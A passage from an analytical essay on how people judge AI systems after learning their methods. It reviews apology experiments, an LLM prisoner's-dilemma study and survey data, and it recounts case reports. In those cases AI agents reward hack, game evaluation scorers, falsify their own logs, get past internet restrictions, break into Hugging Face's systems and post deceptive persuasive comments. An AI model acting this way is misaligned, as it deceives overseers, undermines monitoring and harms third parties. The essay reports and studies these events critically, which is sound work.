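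Responses to a separate question are consistent with this reading. Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it gave a wrong time than after it invented a reference or made a biased suggestion. However, the question was about the mistake, not the apology, so the responses do not show that any of the apologies restored trust.

In the case of bias, the explanatory apology attributed the suggestion to stereotypes in the training data. Some participants thought this justified the chatbot's behaviour or shifted the blame. Across all three mistakes, 12.4% of those who rejected an explanatory apology saw it as an excuse or as blaming something else, and 6.8% said the explanation made the chatbot less credible. Half of those who chose such an apology said they appreciated the explanation.

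The results partly agree with the explosion experiment. People welcome an explanation when it describes an ordinary error, but like it less when it reveals something objectionable about how the system works. But choosing the better of two apologies is a different task from deciding whether to depend on a chatbot. Both replies in every comparison also corrected the error, so the preferences do not show how people would react if the chatbot apologised and then repeated the mistake.

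Ashktorab and colleagues based their three types of apology on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology. Its twelve typical features include acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, recognising the harm, and committing to reform. None of the three apologies in the study promised reform. An explanation can make a mistake understandable, but a user deciding whether to keep relying on the chatbot needs to know whether the mistake will happen again.

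### Whether agents that apologise then cooperate

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) examined whether a machine's apology predicts its conduct, which experiments on human judges cannot show. They studied four language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Each model played against a copy of itself, and no humans took part.

The game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Points were penalties, so lower scores were better. In the standard version, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got 10. In a single round, a player always gets fewer points by defecting, whatever the other does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

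The researchers told the models how the previous round had gone instead of having them play it. Each agent decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and gave a reason. After seeing each other's messages, the agents chose whether to cooperate or defect in the next round. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also offer compensation by taking on some of the other agent's penalty points.

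These are the results after rounds in which only the apologising agent had defected, which is when it had most reason to apologise. The first two columns of figures come from the experiment without compensation, and the last two from the experiment that allowed it:

| Model | Cooperated after apologising | Other agent then cooperated | Offered compensation | Cooperated after compensating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
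| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising, while Mistral did so about half the time. Claude cooperated more often when it had apologised (73% of cases) than when it had not (41%). After rounds in which both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated less often when it had apologised (49%) than when it had not (94%).

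How informative an apology is therefore depends on the model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost all of their own defections, so an apology told an observer hardly anything. They would probably have cooperated anyway, but there were too few cases without an apology to test this. The models' stated reasons were no better a guide, since models often said they had apologised to repair trust but then behaved very differently.

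Offering compensation did not reliably predict whether an agent would cooperate afterwards. Gemini cooperated every time after its own defection, whether or not it had offered compensation. Claude cooperated in only 36% of cases after compensating. When Claude apologised without compensating, both agents cooperated in 9 of 16 cases, so it cooperated in at least 56%. The samples are small, but they do not support the idea that an agent that offers compensation is more likely to cooperate.

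Ufeoshi and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a human apology tends to seem more sincere when the person apologizing sacrifices something to make it. The agents' compensation may have been a poor test of that idea, because the game ended after the next choice and the transferred points had no further effect, so the agents gave up nothing they could have used.

The researchers do not describe the mismatches as deception. Some models called the option that meant defection "cooperation" in their messages, so they may have misread the game. The study also used separate prompts for the apology and the next move, and gave the model a record of what it had written. When it chose its next move, the model was therefore responding to a description of its supposed promise more than it was keeping its word.

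Since the models were not told when to apologise, the results are associations and do not show whether apologising made an agent more or less likely to cooperate. They also do not show how a person would respond to these messages.

### What short experiments leave out

No participant in these experiments interacted with a machine for much more than half an hour. Echo's ten rounds took about 13 minutes, and each mission with the explosive took about 12. The warehouse robot made three errors, more than in most experiments, but a user may see an agent make hundreds. Esterwood and Robert cite earlier research suggesting that apologies and other repairs lose their effect as violations accumulate. In their own experiment, apologies and denials kept working through all three errors for people who saw the robot as highly capable of experience. Neither result shows what happens after months of use.

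The stakes were also low. A participant who chose a wrong box could lose one point and have a slightly smaller chance of a $5 bonus, and the explosion only frightened an imaginary scout. People may forgive a machine more easily in these conditions than they would after losing a customer because of an edited test.

In most of these experiments, the machine explained its failure in words the researchers had written, and participants had no log or other record to check the explanation against. A robot that volunteers an unflattering reason shows some candour, as the partner did when it explained its choice, but the user in the coding case found the edit without any help from the agent. An experiment could separate the effect of the method from the effect of confessing it by giving all participants the same reason for the same failure, but letting some hear it from the robot and others find it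 in the robot's log.

The experiments also provide little evidence about reliance. Participants in the missions had to follow their partner whatever they thought of it. When asked whether they would take it on another mission, their average ratings were 2.8 for the human and 3.2 for the robot after the error explanation, and 2.5 for both after the choice explanation. The difference was not statistically significant. Echo's opponents could retaliate against it but never had to depend on it. People may therefore remain just as reluctant to hand a task to a system after their ratings of its integrity recover.

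### Evidence that a system has changed

A person who apologises and promises to do better will remember the promise and can try to keep it, but a chatbot's apology may have no effect on its later behaviour. Ashktorab and colleagues describe customer-service bots that return to a standard configuration for every user. If such a bot says that a mistake will not happen again, nothing in the conversation makes this true, because the bot will be unchanged for the next user.

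Some philosophers would deny that a chatbot can apologise, since an apology seems to require beliefs and intentions. Ashktorab and colleagues set this objection aside by treating the chatbot's words as something users can imagine to be an apology. This is enough for studying users' reactions, but it doesn't give users a reason to rely on the chatbot's promise, because imagining a commitment doesn't constrain what the chatbot does.

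However, someone else can make the commitment. Participants in that study were asked who controls a chatbot's actions, and 31% of their explanations referred to the people behind it. A developer can retrain the model, restrict what it can access, or withdraw it. A system can also be designed so that its apologies are tied to changes in its conduct. Ufeoshi and colleagues mention a framework by Hadassah Harland and colleagues in which an agent identifies what it did wrong, apologises, and adapts its behaviour to the user's preferences. When such an agent apologised, it would be reporting a change that had some chance of lasting.

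Users still need a way to tell a real change from a claimed one. Evidence of change is useful if an unreformed system, or its developer, would find it hard or expensive to produce. A language model can apologize with almost no effort, and paying for past damage costs a company the same whether or not it has fixed the agent. Compensation may be fair and may please customers, but on its own it is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in the future.

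A guarantee is different because its cost depends on what the agent does next. Suppose a company offers $100 for every edited test file that a user finds, and users find half of them. At the illustrative rates from the theory section, an unreformed agent edits the tests in 30% of runs and a reformed one in 1%. Over 1,000 runs, the guarantee would cost the company $15,000 if the agent has not changed and $500 if it has. A company that expected to pay $15,000 would be less likely to make the offer. The guarantee would be less convincing if the company did not know how its agent behaves, or was rich enough to accept $15,000 as an advertising expense.

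Software also allows a test that nobody could run on the accountant. The developer, or preferably an outside evaluator, can put copies of the old and new agents back into the situation where the old one cheated, and repeat this many times with small variations. The old agent's results show whether the test can expose cheating. If it edits the files in about 30 of 100 runs, the test evidently can, and a new agent that never edits them has probably changed, at least in situations of that kind. If the old agent never edits them either, it may have recognized the test, and the new agent's clean record would then be no better evidence than good conduct under observation.

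## Case reports: what evaluators, companies and users did after discovering a method

Outside the laboratory, people usually learn an AI system's method because a result looks too good, a rival complains or a security alarm goes off. They often have money or a reputation at stake, so case reports show what people do after a discovery, which experiments seldom record. Some discoveries made a system look less skilled, and others left its skill uncertain. The most serious discovery confirmed the system's skill but gave people good reason to doubt its integrity.

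### Less competent than reported

In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites the low-level code of AI programs to make them run faster on Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, which outsiders could not verify, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. One user found a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Sakana then admitted that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation that let it avoid the check for correct results in a number of cases.

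People disagreed about what to call this. Sakana said the system had found a way to cheat. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, blamed a bug in Sakana's code and wrote that two benchmark runs with wildly different results should have made the company "stop and think". Surprisingly, it was the company that called this cheating, perhaps because a system that cheats sounds clever, while a faulty check reflects badly on the staff who wrote it.

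On either description, the speed-ups were no longer good evidence of the system's skill, although Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, thought some of the results were impressive and others bogus. Some of the criticism was aimed at the company. The researcher Shane Gu wrote that a company unable to do basic checks could not be expected to develop good products, in a post reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of notes in Japanese.

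Another developer, Poolside, caught a similar problem itself. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the score of a model in training rose 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming skill. The new score of about 64% would have put it ahead of much bigger models. The staff grew suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump, and they found that the model was reward hacking. Comparing benchmarks was a good check because a real gain in programming skill should show up on several tests, while an exploit often works on only one.

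Anthropic's enzyme claim is harder to assess because nobody outside the company has established how its AI reached the result. Anthropic announced on 23 September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that its Claude agents had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes, which occur in viruses that infect bacteria, are reverse transcriptases, meaning they make DNA copies of RNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Shares in gene-editing companies fell after the announcement.

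Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared them with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. As The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre's main concern was whether Claude had reasoned its way to the result or learned of it from his work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

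The evidence on whether Anthropic used Mestre's work is mixed. Mestre points out that the enzymes are rare and their RNA genes hard to recognise, and that both groups analysed the same raw data from a 2022 experiment. But Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about these systems, and a company Mestre had advised included the enzymes in a 2023 patent filing. Mestre acknowledged that "coincidences happen". NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

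The overlap is only weak evidence that Claude learned from Mestre's drafts, because it would also be fairly likely if two groups had searched similar data for the same feature. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing its exact prompts and the agents' logs. It could also repeat the search with a model it trained before Mestre shared his findings. If that model found the same pattern, his drafts could not have been the source. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because an older model might be less capable.

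Some scientists gave Anthropic's result limited weight for a different reason. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called it interesting but preliminary because it did not demonstrate gene editing. Mestre wound down his projects with Claude and moved to other companies' models, only a month after he began using a new Anthropic tool for scientists. His doubts about where the result came from seem to have changed which models he relied on, whatever he thought of Claude's abilities.

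In November, Mestre raised a similar suspicion about another Anthropic result, this one on vaults, which are hollow cell structures of unknown purpose. The company again denied any influence, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026). Claude helped choose 44 genes that might produce vaults, and seven produced vault-like structures when researchers put them into bacteria. That evidence about the proteins would stand even if the idea had come from Mestre, but Claude would deserve less credit for originality. Yuzhen Ye, a bioinformatician at Indiana University, said that the success depended at least as much on conventional laboratory work as on AI.

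### Competence that depends on the scoring rule

Sometimes evaluators know that a system cheated and still can't say how capable it is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Using its standard agent software, METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested. It had three ways to treat the runs with cheating, and they gave very different answers:

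| Treatment of runs with cheating | METR's estimate | 95% confidence interval | Success rate in an invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 6 of 20, or 30% |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 6 of 12, or 50% |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | n/a | 14 of 20, or 70% |

In the invented example, a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 properly, fails 6 and cheats on 8. An evaluator who wants to estimate how well it would have done without cheating has to make an assumption about those 8 tasks. Counting them as failures assumes the model would have solved none, counting them as successes assumes it would have solved all, and discarding them assumes it would have solved half, as it did with the other 12. A model that cheats mostly when it is stuck would probably have solved few, which supports METR's usual practice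 of counting cheating as failure. But a model may also cheat on tasks it could have solved, if cheating is quicker.

The estimates differ so much partly because METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If a model passes more than half of even the longest tasks, its time horizon is longer than any of them, and METR has to extrapolate. The treatment also affects the model's ranking. With a time horizon of 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, while a horizon of 270 hours would mean it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

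The right choice depends partly on what someone means by competence. A company that wants working software should count an exploited test as a failure, because it still doesn't have the software. Someone who wants to know whether a model could get around security controls might see the same exploit as evidence of skill, but at a different task, so the 270-hour figure would not measure that skill either.

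Evaluators must also decide what counts as cheating. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the evaluation and using strategies the task does not allow. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Gabor and colleagues found nine ambiguous problems in their coding benchmark, *EvilGenie*. In some, the expected answer was arbitrary or contradicted the instructions, so a model could hardly pass without exploiting the tests. Models cheated much more on the ambiguous problems, and the researchers acknowledge that what a model should do with them is debatable.

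METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The openness of the model's misbehavior also reassured METR somewhat, because it suggested that OpenAI would detect worse conduct too. METR might worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

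A score can be just as hard to interpret when nobody alleges cheating. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day in September 2026. The test, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments that people can solve. The foundation got the lower score with standard software that treats every company's models alike, and the higher one with software that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models, but a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software may reasonably care more about the 99.9%. Learning about the software changes how the scores should be interpreted, but it gives no reason to doubt the model's honesty.

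### Agents that broke into another company

In July 2026, OpenAI tested whether AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert, and announced this the next day.

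OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August. On the same day, two METR researchers and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

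The discovery confirmed that the agents were skilled at breaking into computer systems. They exploited previously unknown flaws, and together they achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not. But they were trying to improve their scores, and OpenAI reports that the whole effort did not do so.

On Wijk and colleagues' account, the agents seem to have broken in while looking for a way to make a dishonest method look honest. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the required way, and most had already cheated to get the right answer. They concluded from a published paper about the evaluation that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer, but OpenAI's version checked only the answer. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys". OpenAI calls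 attempts to look up solutions a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer.

At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the ones the investigators found were small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But people read the same records, and a user can treat a log as proof of what an agent did only if the agent could not have altered it.

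Early judgements of the agents' intentions were fairly lenient. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents might not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The August evidence supports Carreira's view that the agents weren't malicious, but it weakens Fortune's suggestion. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly took part. A few refused, including one that wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't."

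In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the lack of malice reduces the damage to the agents' perceived benevolence but not to their perceived integrity, because they knowingly broke rules that the people judging them accept. It is less clear how far this applies to other products. OpenAI later found that in the same kind of evaluation, models compromised infrastructure up to 100 times less often, or even less, when they ran with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This result, which OpenAI measured itself, supports the earlier point that one bad act is good evidence mainly of how an agent will behave in similar situations.

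The incident also weakened the reassurance METR had found in June. METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of the models it used internally, but OpenAI's monitors did not cover the July evaluations. The incident raised doubts about OpenAI's own competence as well. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what that activity meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

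### Users misled about who was writing

*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) describes how researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. The researchers posted from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, while the forum's members thought they were debating with one another. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

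The AI made over a thousand comments. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, it posed in some as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To make the comments more persuasive, another AI system searched members' posting histories for clues to their age, race, location and politics, 404 Media later reported.

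According to Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*, a draft of the study reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The study measured this by how often members awarded a "delta", which acknowledges that a comment has changed someone's mind. If the figure is right, the AI was very good at persuasion, and this makes the concealment more serious because more people changed their minds while mistaken about who was arguing with them. A delta does not show whether a member changed back after learning the truth.

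The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended. The moderators alerted the forum's 3.8 million members in April 2025 and also complained to the university. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025) and prepared formal legal demands against the researchers. The university stood by its approval of the study but had warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

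The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators rejected this, and Willison quotes their reply: "We think this was wrong." Because the researchers still defended their decision, the apology gave the moderators little reason to expect better conduct next time.

The moderators seem to have objected mainly to experimenting on people without their consent, since they did not object to research on AI persuasion as such. According to Administrata, they had helped more than a dozen research teams, and they considered an earlier OpenAI experiment acceptable because it used an offline archive of the forum. They blamed the researchers, who had chosen to hide the AI, more than the AI.

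### How companies tried to regain trust

Sakana apologised to its readers, strengthened its evaluation and promised to revise its paper. This was a sensible response to a faulty measurement, because outsiders could test the new evaluation. Mestre could make no comparable check and had only Anthropic's word that it had not trained Claude on his conversations. Anthropic's denial may well be true, but he still stopped using Claude.

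OpenAI changed much more after the Hugging Face incident. It withdrew the research model and paused some training of models intended for release. It began monitoring the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluations where they use tools. When the most severe alerts go off, staff must normally pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also expanded training that rewards a model for how it goes about a task, including for stopping when the task is impossible.

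OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this is useful but limited evidence that it would catch a different attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

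OpenAI also let outsiders examine the evidence. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They could not publish everything they wanted to, because OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly because they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

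The investigators also had far too much material to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying and described their deception too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but could not be sure they would have noticed if it had.

The scope of the outsiders' investigation excluded OpenAI's planned fixes, including whether they worked, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder's report of METR's recommendations, a full investigation would cover both and could take weeks or months. The outsiders' work therefore added little evidence that OpenAI's agents would behave better in future, though it made the company's account of the attack more credible.

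Events in September suggest the repairs were at best incomplete. On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models. Later that month, it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

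Like compensation, a pause costs a company about the same whether or not it fixes the problem, so it is better evidence that the company takes the matter seriously than that the next model will be safe. Shelving a model after a failed test is more informative, because it shows that the test can catch this kind of misconduct and that, at least once, OpenAI acted on a result it can't have wanted.

### Why the cases are hard to generalise from

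These cases became known because somebody discovered the method and made it public, so they are not typical of how AI systems work or of how people react. Methods that stay hidden produce no case reports. Companies that look for misconduct and publish what they find may seem worse than companies that don't look. Rogero describes many cases of reward hacking in 2026 that look deliberate, but a growing number of reports can reflect more thorough checking as well as more cheating. Opinion polls avoid part of this problem because they include people who have no discovery to report.

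The cases also lack comparison groups. Mestre might have been just as upset if a rival team of biologists had announced the enzymes first, and researchers might have criticised Sakana just as harshly if a human engineer had made the faulty claim. To find out how much the AI's method mattered, someone would have to compare reactions to cases with the same result and the same damage but different methods. The two studies on r/changemyview come closest, but they differed in many other ways, including whether the AI argued with real people.

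Trust in a system is hard to separate from trust in its maker. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but we can't tell from this what he thought of the agents. Mestre's behaviour is slightly better evidence. He moved to other companies' models, whereas he would probably have gone back to working without AI if he had lost trust in AI systems generally. This suggests he blamed Anthropic, even though Claude was the system he stopped using.

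## Surveys of public trust

The people in the case reports had discovered something specific, such as a false speed-up or a break-in. Most people have never looked into how an AI system works, but pollsters regularly ask them what they think of AI. Surveys can show whether the public rates AI's ability and ethics differently, and whether opinion changes after an incident in the news.

### Ability and ethics in 47 countries

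*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, comes closest to separating competence from integrity. The study surveyed 48,340 adults online in 47 countries, with at least 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI systems have the technical ability to provide accurate output and a helpful service. They also rated how far they agreed that AI systems are safe, secure and ethically sound, for example that they are fair and respect privacy.

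| Judgement of AI systems | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| At least somewhat agreed that they are technically able | 65% |
| At least somewhat agreed that they are safe and ethical | 52% |
| Found them trustworthy overall | 58% |
| At least somewhat willing to trust them | 46% |

According to *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), the team's summary, people trusted AI's ability more than its safety in all 47 countries. In Finland, about half the respondents thought AI systems provide a helpful service, but a third thought they are safe and secure. In Egypt, the figures were 83% and 72%.

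The 13-point gap is weaker evidence about integrity than it seems, because the second judgement covers more than integrity. Someone who expects hackers to steal their medical records will doubt that an AI system is secure but may have no opinion on whether it is honest. It is also easier to agree that a system is helpful than that it does no harm, so part of the gap may exist because the second question is stricter.

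Fewer people were willing to trust AI than found it trustworthy, which Gillespie and colleagues attribute to the risk involved. Like Mayer and colleagues, they define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. They asked people how willing they were to trust AI in a particular application. In healthcare, 52% were willing, compared with 44% for generative AI tools and 42% for AI in human resources. The researchers suggest that people partly extend to healthcare AI the trust they have in doctors. In their statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust was whether people thought that laws and safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Answers about AI systems therefore partly reflect people's views of those in charge of them.

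The fieldwork ended 18 months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the team does not appear to have published a later wave. Evidence on the summer of 2026 therefore has to come from American polls, whose questions are mostly broader.

### What American pollsters asked in 2026

Two polls from before the disclosure provide a baseline. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) describes Quinnipiac University's March poll, and Tangermann's *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (2026) describes the Pew Research Center's June survey. In September, CBS News and YouGov ran a poll, covered in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, and Reuters and Ipsos ran another, covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac published a new poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), at the end of that month.

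Two more polls came out in October. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports one by the AP-NORC Center, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the other, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

| Poll | Date and number of adults | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
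| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March, 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or good in people's daily lives | 55% more harm |
| Pew | June, 3,488 | The increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
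| Reuters/Ipsos | Same poll | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried that they have not |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Whether AI will do more harm or good in people's daily lives | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
| Quinnipiac | Same poll | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 45% none at all, 29% not so much |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast |
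| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

These percentages are hard to compare because the surveys differ in wording and answer options. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that all had more negative answers than positive ones. But many people choose a middle answer when offered one. In Pew's survey, 37% did so, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

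The two polls about AI's effect on society show how much this can matter. In September, half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while in October nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose good or bad. Negative opinion was higher in the October poll (57%, compared with 39% in September), and so was positive opinion (42%, compared with 11%). The difference in the questions is a much more likely explanation than a sudden shift in opinion within a month.

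### Whether opinion moved after the disclosures

A fair test of change compares answers to the same question. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who saw a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since it began asking in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. When two polls each have a margin of error, the margin for the change between them is larger:

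margin for the change = √(margin of poll 1² + margin of poll 2²)

If the August poll had the same margin of error, the margin for the change is about 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could be chance. Even with ideal random sampling, Reuters/Ipsos would need to poll about 2,000 people in each month for a 3-point rise to equal the margin.

The August poll was also too late to serve as a baseline for the first disclosure, because OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. At most, the rise could reflect the detailed reports that OpenAI and the outside investigators published on 26 August. Other news could also have affected the September poll. By then, an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger to humanity, and leading AI companies had called for slower development. Of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents, 69% said they had followed the news about those calls.

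Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life is a better test because the pollster asked it in both March and September. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, which Quinnipiac calls little changed. If both polls had the March margin of 3.3 points, the true change was probably between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. A large rise in this kind of pessimism is therefore unlikely, though good news about AI may have offset the effect of bad news.

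Opinion of AI was already getting worse before the July incident. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports polling by Bentley University and Gallup in which the share who believed that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. A small increase in concern in the autumn might therefore have happened without any new disclosure.

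Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but there is no earlier reading to compare this with. Other polls suggest that this distrust is not new. CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults in mid-May why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities named scientific advances or making tasks easier. In the Bentley-Gallup polling, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. People who already thought the companies were self-interested had less reason to change their minds in July.

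### Companies, technology and systems

Even a clear change in these answers would be weak evidence of how people judge a system after learning its method. People may distrust a company's leaders because of what they say about jobs but still think its chatbot is honest, or they may think AI is developing too fast because it works so well. Answers about AI in general also vary with people's politics. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society.

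When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing harm. This fits the reactions of several people in the case reports, who were angrier at the researchers or the company than at the AI. But someone who worries mainly about human misuse may still have lost trust in the agents.

The ABC poll includes a question closer to the subject of the summer's disclosures. Of those polled, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs and 33% of it causing human extinction. People who saw a high risk of hacking must think AI is skilled enough to break in, but they may have been imagining either an agent breaking a rule on its own or a criminal giving it orders. Their answer is therefore better evidence of perceived competence than of perceived integrity.

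### Use rises while trust does not

Sales and usage figures might seem to be better evidence than opinions, since people have to act on them. By that measure, Americans trust AI more each year. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* compares Quinnipiac's March poll with the one from April 2025:

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for research | 37% | 51% |
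| Use AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Have never used AI | 33% | 27% |
| Expect more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |

Over the same period, people's expectation of harm got worse, but the share who trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time barely changed, despite the article's title. That share was 21% in March.

These figures show that many people use AI without much trust in it. Even if everyone in the trusting 21% was among the 51% of adults who used AI for research, at least 30% of adults, or about six in ten of those users, did so without saying that they usually trust what it tells them.

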